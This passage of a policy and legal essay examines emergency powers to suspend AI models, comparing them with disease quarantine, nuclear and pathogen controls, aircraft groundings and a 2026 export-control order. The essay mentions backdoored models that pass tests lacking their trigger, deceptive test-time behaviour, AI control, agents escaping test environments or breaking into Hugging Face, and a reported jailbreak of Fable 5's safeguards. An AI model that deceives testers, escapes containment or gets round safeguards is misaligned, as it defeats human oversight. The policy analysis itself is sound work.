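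Hubinger and colleagues built in the hidden behaviour deliberately, so their experiment does not show that it arises by accident. It does show that a model can pass every test that omits the trigger. Tests are therefore better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out. This matters less for misuse, because if users have found a way around a model's safeguards, testers can check whether the same method still works after the repair, though other methods may remain.

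The comparison with quarantine fails if officials suspect that the model behaves well only during tests. Passing tests would not show that the model is safe, so the developer would have no way to meet the conditions for release, and the order would in effect be a ban. Officials should have to justify it as a ban, with a fuller hearing than a quarantine allows.

An approach that researchers call AI control could justify partly lifting a quarantine order. Testers assume that the model will misbehave and check whether the monitoring and access limits around it would stop the harm. A model that passes could return to limited service even though nobody has shown it to be trustworthy. This works only while the model cannot defeat the safeguards, and it would not justify an unrestricted release.

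### Copies and rivals

Quarantine can work even if health officers miss some infected people, because an outbreak dies out as long as each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. At least 30 passengers had left the Hondius before anyone documented the outbreak on board, and officials let seven Americans among them monitor themselves at home. An order to contain an AI model could fail if officials miss a single copy, because its holder can make more.

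An isolation order has to cover every known copy of the model, including any that customers run on their own machines. The developer would need an up-to-date register of those customers. The register should also include adapted versions, which may share the original's faults. Livestock officials deal with a similar problem by restricting movements from farms around an infected one, whether or not those farms have sick animals. Isolation is impossible once a developer has published the model's weights, and calling an order against those weights a quarantine would mislead people about how much protection it gives.

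The remaining difficulty is competition. Quarantining one exposed passenger reduces the risk of infection even if another goes free. With AI, the benefit depends on the danger. If an agent escapes its test environment, isolating the model behind it helps even if other companies sell similar models. But if the worry is that a model helps people design pathogens, and two rivals offer the same help, determined users will switch, so officials would have to isolate all three models at once to achieve much.

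An order covering many models at once would bring back the legal problem from the cruise litigation, where the judge accepted the detention of individual ships but not of the whole fleet. An order against one model is the easiest to defend in court but often the least useful against misuse. Congress could reduce this conflict by adapting the disease list in section 361. The president or an expert agency would publish a list of dangerous capabilities in advance. Officials could then isolate any model for which they had specific evidence of a listed capability, but would have to make a separate finding for each model.

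## Controls on hazardous materials

Under the US laws that control plutonium and anthrax, a regulator lists the dangerous materials in advance, or sets a quantity above which its rules apply, and nobody may hold them without a licence. Licence holders must keep an inventory and admit inspectors. If something goes wrong, the regulator can issue an order that takes effect immediately. These requirements make such an order practical because officials already know who has the material and where they keep it, but officials have no comparable register of model weights.

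### Nuclear material

Private companies have held fissile material under licence since Congress ended the state's monopoly on it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues the licences. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* apply to quantities of one gram or more of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235. A company that discovers a loss or theft must tell the NRC within an hour. The sender must report each transfer by the end of the next working day, and the recipient within ten days, so that the NRC can compare the two records. Anyone licensed to hold more than 350 grams must also physically count the stock at least once a year.

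Plants with material of moderate strategic significance count it every nine months. They compare the result with their records and estimate how much of any gap imprecise measurement could explain. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they must report a gap in plutonium that exceeds both 200 grams and three times the standard error. A plant with a standard error of 100 grams would report a gap of more than 300 grams.

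The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally lets the recipient contest an order before it takes effect. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, it can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires this, or if somebody wilfully broke the rules. The recipient can then challenge the immediate effect, and the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) puts the burden of proof on the agency's staff. These orders can apply to individuals. In 2006 the NRC used one to bar David Geisen, a former employee of an Ohio nuclear plant, from the industry for five years.

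The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC take back nuclear material as soon as it revokes a licence. In cases of extreme importance to defence or public safety, the NRC can take back the material, or enter the plant and run it, before any of the usual procedures, though it must pay for the use of the plant. The U.S. Code's *Terms of licenses* makes every licence subject to a reserved right of this kind, so a company knows about it before building anything. An AI licence could reserve a similar right over a data centre.

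### Dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program controls several dozen germs and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and ricin. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it. A laboratory must register before it can hold any of them, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before registration and can return unannounced.

The US Federal Select Agent Program treats toxins and living germs differently. A researcher can keep a small amount of ricin without registering, because ricin can't reproduce. No such exemption exists for anthrax or Ebola, since a laboratory can grow more from a tiny sample. Inventories of living agents therefore record vials and who has handled them, and the amount in each vial matters little. AI model weights are even easier to multiply, because copying them takes no laboratory skill.

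The program can also issue an order that takes effect immediately. In July 2019 the CDC halted research on listed agents at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, after inspectors found failures, including in how it treated contaminated waste water. Nobody outside the laboratory had fallen ill. The CDC allowed limited work again in November and full operations the following spring. Officials could act on the breach because safety rules existed and they had inspected the building. An AI regulator without inspectors would probably learn of a similar breach only after an accident or from a whistleblower.

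The program has much less control over information. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had built horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. The genetic sequence of smallpox has been public for decades. The rules cover DNA that can directly produce a listed virus, but someone who only downloads the sequence has no physical material for an inspector to seize.

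### Orders that need no licence

Some safety regulators can issue immediate orders to people who never needed a licence. These powers matter for AI because no US law requires developers to get a licence before training a model.

| Field | Who can issue the order | Finding required | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport of hazardous materials | Secretary of Transportation | An imminent hazard | The Secretary rescinds it, or a requested review overruns |
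| Waste | Environmental Protection Agency | Waste that may present an imminent and substantial danger | The recipient completes the required work |
| Mines | An inspector on site | A condition likely to cause death or serious harm before anyone can fix it | An inspector finds that the danger has gone |
| Aviation | Head of the Federal Aviation Administration | A safety emergency that requires immediate action | The agency finds the order no longer necessary |

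The power over hazardous materials transport has the most carefully drafted limits. Under 49 U.S.C. 5121(d), the Secretary of Transportation can act without notice or a hearing, but only as far as necessary to remove the hazard. The written order must describe the danger and explain how to obtain relief. Anyone who petitions within 20 days gets a review. If the review is not finished 30 days after the petition, the order lapses unless the Secretary finds in writing that the hazard continues.

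In October 2016 the government used this power to ban the Samsung Galaxy Note 7 from aircraft because some of the phones had caught fire. The aviation regulator had first issued advice to passengers on 8 September, and Samsung recalled many of the phones a week later. But replacement phones overheated too, and Samsung stopped production without finding the cause. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order* (2016) then forbade anyone to carry the phone on a plane, even switched off in a pocket. A passenger who disobeyed faced a civil penalty of up to $179,933 per violation per day, and possibly prison.

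The order treats a hazard as imminent when there is a substantial likelihood that death, serious injury or similar harm may occur before a formal proceeding could reasonably finish. If a hearing on an AI model would take six months and the evidence pointed to a serious attack within two, the danger would be imminent under this test, even if no attack was likely this week. The definition would help a regulator that receives an early warning, provided it can at least roughly estimate the likelihood of harm.

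Waste law has a lower threshold. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order a clean-up when waste "may present" an imminent and substantial danger, and courts do not require proof that anyone has been harmed. Under the Superfund law, which covers contaminated sites, the recipient generally cannot challenge an order in court until the EPA enforces it. General Electric argued that this was unconstitutional because a company that refused faced heavy daily fines, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2010. A company that obeys can recover its reasonable costs, with interest, if it proves that it was not liable or that the order was arbitrary. Congress could borrow this arrangement for AI, since it gets companies to comply quickly and still compensates them for some official mistakes.

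Mine inspectors can act fastest. An inspector who finds an imminent danger, such as explosive gas, must order everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to fix it. He does not need a court's permission, whereas a workplace inspector who finds a similar danger in a factory does. Federal law requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year, which gives them the opportunity and the knowledge to use this power. The mine's owner must pay the idled miners for the rest of the shift, even if a later review overturns the order.

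A resident inspector at an AI company could have a similar power to order staff to stop using a model until a security hole is closed. The order would be modest, and the inspector could lift it the same day. This power would suit visible faults, such as a test machine with an open internet connection. If the concern was that a model was deceiving its testers, a more senior official would need to decide, because one inspector could not see that during a site inspection.

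### Grounding the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took three days to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash. Lion Air Flight 610 had crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing another 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed. AIN (2019) reported that the FAA was the last authority in the world to act, a few hours after Canada. President Trump announced the grounding, which reversed the agency's initial support for the plane (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*).

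The decision changed because investigators found wreckage showing how the Ethiopian plane was configured just after take-off, and satellite data gave a clearer picture of its flight path. In its grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA found "some similarities" between the crashes that justified investigating a possible shared cause. The order allowed flights without passengers for repairs, storage and testing, and anyone with a substantial interest could challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

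The possibility of a shared cause was enough for the order, but the FAA wanted much more before it would lift it. Investigators traced both crashes to software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. The FAA proposed repairs in August 2020, took public comments and approved the new design in November. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, the agency required four changes:

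1. new flight-control software to prevent MCAS from activating wrongly;
2. a cockpit alert when the two sensors disagree;
3. revised instructions for pilots;
4. rerouted wiring in the tail controls.

Each aircraft also needed a sensor test and a flight without passengers, and pilots needed new training. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) released the planes in stages. Newly built planes could fly once they had certificates for the new design, while those already in US service first needed the repairs.

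Some investigations are much shorter. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737-9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. Inspectors knew which panel to examine, so the first planes returned to service within three weeks. How long an order lasts depends largely on how well investigators can locate the fault. They can seldom trace an AI model's behaviour to one component, so an AI order modelled on the 2019 MAX grounding might last for years.

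The case also shows that a regulator with a strong power may hesitate to use it. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It had the legal authority and expertise to ground the plane, but did so only after a second crash.

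### Chips

AI chips are the easiest part of AI to inventory. They have serial numbers, and a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers. A regulator could adopt the nuclear rule that the buyer and seller must each record every transfer, and investigate any mismatch. It could then order a data centre to disconnect a known number of chips and send an inspector to check.

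The inventory would have to be very accurate. If a country held 10 million advanced chips, losing track of 1% would leave 100,000 unaccounted for, enough to train a frontier model. Some nuclear plants must report that their measurements are too imprecise when the error reaches 0.125%, but even that error would leave 12,500 chips unaccounted for. Anyone training a model on the missing chips would have to gather and power them in one place, which is hard to hide, but advances in distributed training could let developers spread a run over many small sites.

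Barnett and colleagues assessed how ready the tools for tracking and monitoring chips were in 2025. They saw no technical obstacle to following shipments or inspecting data centres. But they gave a low readiness rating to built-in hardware that reports a chip's location, meaning that it had no working prototype or that important parts were still undefined. Older chips would lack this hardware, and smuggled chips have no reliable records. Officials would therefore have to find much of the existing stock by ordinary investigation.

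Chips are also much more useful than plutonium. The same chip can train a dangerous model or help a hospital read X-rays, so an inspector who finds chips learns little about the danger they pose. A sensible law would not require most people to have a licence. It could apply only to large clusters, just as ricin controls exempt small amounts.

### Training computation

Regulators usually measure a training run by the number of computing operations it uses. The reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order applied to runs above 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold resembles a weight limit for uranium, because a developer can estimate the figure before starting and officials can check it against the size of the data centre.

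Nuclear thresholds last because physics sets a minimum on how much material a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used eight kilograms of plutonium as its planning figure for decades. In AI, better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take between about 3 × 10²² and 10²⁵ operations in two years.

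After two years, that means about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations on the slow estimate or about 2.8 × 10²² on the fast one. If the original run needed 100,000 chips, a run of the same length would need about 11,000 chips on the slow estimate and only 28 on the fast one. A regulator could inspect every site with 11,000 chips, but could hardly inspect every site with 28. Because the range is so wide, officials also could not schedule reductions in the threshold with any confidence.

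A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before answering, and a limit on training does not cover this. Many large training runs produce nothing dangerous. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk was too uncertain to support rules based on such thresholds. Cohere had a commercial interest in lighter regulation, but the decline in computing requirements supports part of her argument. A threshold is a reasonable way to decide who must register and report, but an emergency order should require evidence about the particular model.

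### Weights

Model weights fit the hazardous-material system worst because an inventory cannot reveal their theft. A plant can detect the theft of 300 grams of plutonium because its stock is 300 grams short, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the developer with every file.

Weights are even harder to track during ordinary training because, as Barnett points out, developers hold many copies on different chips and save intermediate versions. Even tamper-proof logs might miss weights that someone extracted by measuring the hardware's physical signals, which would be easier for the developer than for an outside thief.

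A regulator can still control access. It could require a list of everyone who can open the files and a limit on how fast data can leave the building. At 10 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte model would take nearly 28 hours to copy out, which gives guards time to notice, but a thief who compressed it tenfold would need less than three hours. Researchers are also working on models that run only on particular hardware. This would tie the weights to physical objects that a regulator can count, but Barnett and colleagues also rated this idea low for readiness.

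### *The Closing Window*

In an August 2026 paper, Barnett examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they later concluded that they had to. He imagines a regime that bans training runs above a threshold, gathers large groups of chips into monitored data centres and lets people keep using existing safe models. He identifies fifteen developments that could make this regime unworkable and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. The five are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, steady improvement in training methods, a new approach that needs far less computation, and the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without people.

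He considers four of these developments reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and governments' refusal to accept inspection. The spread of untracked chips falls in between. The developments also reinforce each other. For instance, untracked chips do more damage to the regime as training becomes cheaper.

Barnett doubts that anyone would recognise the point of no return before passing it, so he wants governments to prepare early. He recommends locating existing chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, developing ways to monitor how chips are used, requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities and incidents, and starting talks between the United States and China. These measures would give officials the information that nuclear regulators already have when they write an emergency order, though they would not halt AI development.

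Barnett's case is persuasive on chips, because records are easy to create at the time of sale and hard to reconstruct later. It is weaker on timing. If no evidence can show when the window is about to close, none can show that waiting is safe, so the same argument would justify stricter measures every year. Barnett also assumes that governments want high assurance about every large training run in the world, and he accepts that his measures matter less to those satisfied with lower assurance. A state that only wants to suspend one company's model for a month, for example, needs a much smaller system.

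### Objections

The most serious objection to the wider plan is surveillance. A lasting halt would probably require limits on research, because otherwise better methods would keep undermining the threshold. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly about their work. Barnett and colleagues also suggest monitoring researchers' computers, and they rate the tracking of key people as technically ready. If they are right, only law and politics would stop a government from doing it. Nuclear engineers accept background checks when they take the job, but AI researchers include students working on laptops who have not agreed to any such checks.

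Location reporting worries some chip buyers too. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that any built-in means of disabling chips would help hackers. It later developed optional software that reports where a chip is. A location check is much less intrusive than a remote off switch, so Congress could require only the location check.

Control over chips could also concentrate power. Barnett would limit direct sales to small buyers and have them rent computing from large cloud companies, which are easier to watch. This would strengthen a few very large firms and the officials who could give them orders. Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures would greatly expand government authority, but reply that controlling dangerous models after release would be even more intrusive. That may be true of the most dangerous models, but it is no reason to expect the early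 powers to stay narrow. Congress would have to limit them in the statute, for example by letting inspectors count chips without reading customers' data.

Restrictions would also deprive people of useful technology. In December 2016 Samsung released an update to stop the remaining Note 7 phones from charging, and the mobile network Verizon at first refused to distribute it because some customers might have no other phone for emergencies. Switching off a data centre could interrupt services that hospitals or banks rely on. Barnett's regime avoids much of this by leaving existing models running, but the public would still lose the benefits that better models might have brought. If research into efficiency were banned, AI would also be more expensive and use more electricity than it otherwise would.

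These objections apply least to a register of large chip clusters. Chips are also the part of AI most like a hazardous material, because officials can count them, inspect the sites that hold them and order an operator to disconnect them. A large training run is more like an operating reactor, which an inspector can find and stop, but this works only while such runs remain large. Published model weights, like the smallpox genome, cannot be recalled. Health officials therefore have to watch the laboratories that could make the virus from its sequence, and AI regulators would have to watch the computers that could run the model.

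## The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export-control law to two Anthropic models. Under this law, a company may need the government's permission to send sensitive technology abroad. The United States had no register of AI models or licensing law for their developers, so officials turned to export controls, which in AI the department had applied almost only to chips.

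Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos in April. According to Mondaq, it was so good at finding software flaws that the company let only a few dozen security firms, technology companies and government users test it. Asia Times reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, three days before the order. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos for the general public, with safeguards against its use for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks and relied on monitoring to catch them.

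Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it, reported a way around the safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who claimed that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic's statement does not mention any such request. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later claimed that the export controls followed within two hours of the refusal (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

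The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

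Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. A few weeks earlier it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which probably made a long court fight unattractive. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. The letter allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and it became publicly available again the next day.

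By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, tried to defeat the filter before Anthropic deployed it, according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the filter also blocked harmless programming tasks more often, which made Fable 5 less useful.

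### How serious was the bypass?

Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called it narrow and said it consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

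Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, summarises press reports as describing access to Mythos's unrestricted abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. This would be more serious than finding old flaws in one program, because a model that writes new attacks on demand could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

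The new filter shows that the technique got past the old safeguards. It doesn't show how much damage the technique could have done, and the government has published no evaluation. The most useful evidence would be a comparison between Fable 5 and the models that stayed online, because if GPT-5.5 was equally capable, attackers could have switched to it. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for such a comparison (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

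### The legal argument, step by step

For the order to be lawful, the government has to establish four things:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers the models. The Act lets Commerce control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses.
2. Commerce may impose the control on one company by letter.
3. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export.
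4. Letting a foreigner use a model over the internet gives that person the technology.

Commerce had not previously treated an AI model as controlled technology. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have covered model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed to develop, produce or use.

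Letters to individual companies are much better established. Lawyers call them is-informed letters, because Commerce informs a company that a specified export needs a licence, effective immediately. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they often precede a wider public restriction.

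The letter to Anthropic was far broader than usual. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet he restricted foreigners from every country. He also cited the Act's section on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person. The government might answer that a Chinese agent can easily open an account under a Canadian name, but that risk would justify identity checks at least as well as a worldwide ban.

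The rule about foreigners inside the country is also old. If an American engineer shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The government therefore had a plausible case regarding Anthropic's foreign employees who handled model weights.

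The law is much harder to apply to ordinary users because they never receive the weights. Anthropic's computers run the model and send back only its answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this does not release the model's technology to anyone. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, since nothing has been revealed. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

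The government's best reply relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, then selling answers might amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs but people can't readily read. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the original source from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is persuasive for an ordinary customer who asks a few questions a day, but less so for an account that sends millions.

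Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, are themselves controlled technology. This would fit the danger better, but it would support a ban only on those answers, not on every use of the model. To justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers, which was the fact in dispute.

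In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote access to technology already covered by export law. The bill is further evidence that Commerce lacks this power now, because it would otherwise be unnecessary. But a court might reply that legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

Sanctions might have been an alternative, since the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But the Harvard Law Review considers that route even weaker because the Act exempts informational materials. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

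A court might well have upheld a rule keeping foreign employees away from the weights, but that was the least important part of the order. The ban on hundreds of millions of ordinary users was harder to defend because it depended on a reading of "export" that Commerce had rejected for years.

### The five questions

The government gave its least satisfactory answer on the trigger, one of the five questions that any emergency power raises. The regulation requires an unacceptable risk that an export will help a foreign military intelligence service. Lutnick gave no facts to support this finding, and Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reports. When a member asked whether his bureau had done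 the analysis, he said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation handled such work.

Lutnick could decide without asking any other department. When a company applies for an export licence, the departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application. Kessler testified that is-informed letters do not need those departments' formal approval, that no interagency review took place and that the law required none. That may not settle the question, because, as the four House members pointed out, Lutnick had also relied on the section about emerging technology. They asked whether he had followed that section's separate rules on interagency review and public notice.

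A company that receives such a letter has few ways to get it overturned. It can apply for a licence and, if Commerce refuses, appeal to a senior official in the same department. It can also sue, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the general federal statute on challenging agencies in court, so the company would mainly have to show that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. A judge would be unlikely to hear a complaint that the evidence was merely weak, which was Anthropic's main objection.

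Legion LegalTech, a Californian customer that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded Commerce's authority. Although the company is American, it had lost the use of Fable 5 because its programmers include Canadians working in Canada. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

Lutnick required a licence for one group of users but did not order a shutdown, and Anthropic had to work out how to comply. The first letter had no exception for organisations that used the models to defend their own networks. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The second letter's list of approved users suggests that Commerce could have offered a narrower restriction earlier, had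 it prepared one.

The order was to last "until further notice". It had no expiry date and no published conditions for ending it. In the second letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic with progress on safeguards and a commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing these models. Only the progress on safeguards dealt with the bypass. The government seems to have obtained a say over future releases as one condition of lifting the order, which a regulator with fixed conditions for lifting it could not have done. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time.

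The suspension harmed Anthropic and its customers. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that it could not recover ground lost to competitors in the meantime. As a plaintiff, Legion had reason to emphasize the harm, but even companies that got through the suspension easily had learned that an American model could suddenly become unavailable on a Friday evening.

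### A rule about foreigners

The order applied only to foreigners, but it stopped every American from using the models because it took effect immediately, mistakes could lead to prosecution, and Anthropic had never needed to know its users' citizenship. A bank that received a similar order could have blocked its foreign customers and kept serving the rest.

The next order may therefore work differently. Mondaq reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the suspension so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality. If developers learn to identify which users are foreign, a letter like Lutnick's would cut off only those users and leave a dangerous model available to more than 300 million Americans. A government could use such a letter to force a general shutdown only if the developer lacked adequate citizenship records.

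Export law also does not cover dangers that stay inside the country. If a developer sells a model only to verified Americans and one of them uses it to attack the power grid in Texas, there is no export for Commerce to license. The same is true of a training run, or of a model that American staff test on the developer's own computers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test, not a product sold to foreigners.

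An order could still disrupt a developer's internal work by barring its foreign staff, since many AI researchers are not citizens. But this is a poor substitute for a power to stop the work, because American staff could continue it. Rozenshtein warns that such an order might also exclude the people best able to repair the fault. Commerce apparently came to see the problem, since the second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again.

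### Was the order justified?

The government can make a reasonable case. Its warning came from a company with a financial interest in Anthropic's success, which had no obvious reason to raise a false alarm. The government says it first asked for a voluntary fix. If the bypass was as bad as Sacks claimed, every extra day would have let more attackers use it, and no other statute offered as quick a response. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is otherwise highly critical, acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

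Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if third-party tests showed unacceptable risks. The company objected that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent such jailbreaks. It also wanted a statutory procedure based on technical facts.

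Independent lawyers mostly took positions between these two. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face but the facts unclear, and called for Congress to set standards. Just Security criticised Commerce for leaving other developers to guess what would prompt a similar letter. Many observers also suspected that a grudge lay behind the order, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the settlement but called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

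The criticism of the process is more convincing, because it holds whether or not the bypass was serious. Commerce could address some of it without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests publishing a control in a temporary category that the regulations reserve for newly sensitive technology. Every developer would then know which technical abilities worried the government. At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models, but he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

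### From voluntary review to "de facto licensing"

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before Lutnick's letter. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the order's central mechanism. National security agencies would build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify for review. If it was, they could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners who would also get it early.

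The executive order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, and Just Security notes that the order invoked no statute that could have supported such a system. But NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that a mandatory system would also need a benchmark for dangerous models.

The letter to Anthropic changed what "voluntary" meant to other developers. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a general release in early July. At the House hearing later that month, a member asked whether the government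 could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

Critics concluded that the government had created a licensing system without admitting it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument from the right in June, and the Center for American Progress made it from the left later in the summer. In October Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, repeated the charge of "de facto" licensing in Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the White House's framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders could not answer these questions because the White House had finalised the framework in August without publishing it. According to Stan (2026), in *A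 secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies had seen a preview, but open-source developers had mostly been left out.

"De facto licensing" describes the pressure fairly but overstates the law. A true licensing system makes it an offence to release a model without permission, whereas a developer that ignores the framework commits no offence but risks a letter afterwards. That letter would rest on a doubtful reading of export law, and it would not affect the developer's American business if the developer could identify its foreign users. The threat works best against companies that cannot identify their foreign users or cannot withstand weeks of uncertainty while they test the law in court, which in practice may include most developers.

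Officials have since made the threat more openly. In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael, one of its vice chairs, said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. On 4 November he promised that within a week or two the government would publish a list of the laws that apply to AI laboratories (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). He also warned that without such a framework Congress might write a law that could "kill the industry".

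The formal commitments remain voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, and on 3 December they met officials to set dates for carrying it out. Under the main deadlines listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company has until the end of 2026 to appoint an outside auditor and set up an internal team to check that its models are safe. It is also to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Auditors could supply some of the evidence that was missing in June, but neither they nor the task force gains the power to stop a model. Bills that would create that power, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, had not become law by late November.

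## Shutdown orders proposed in the United States

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a shutdown power specifically for AI. One of their reasons was the June order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

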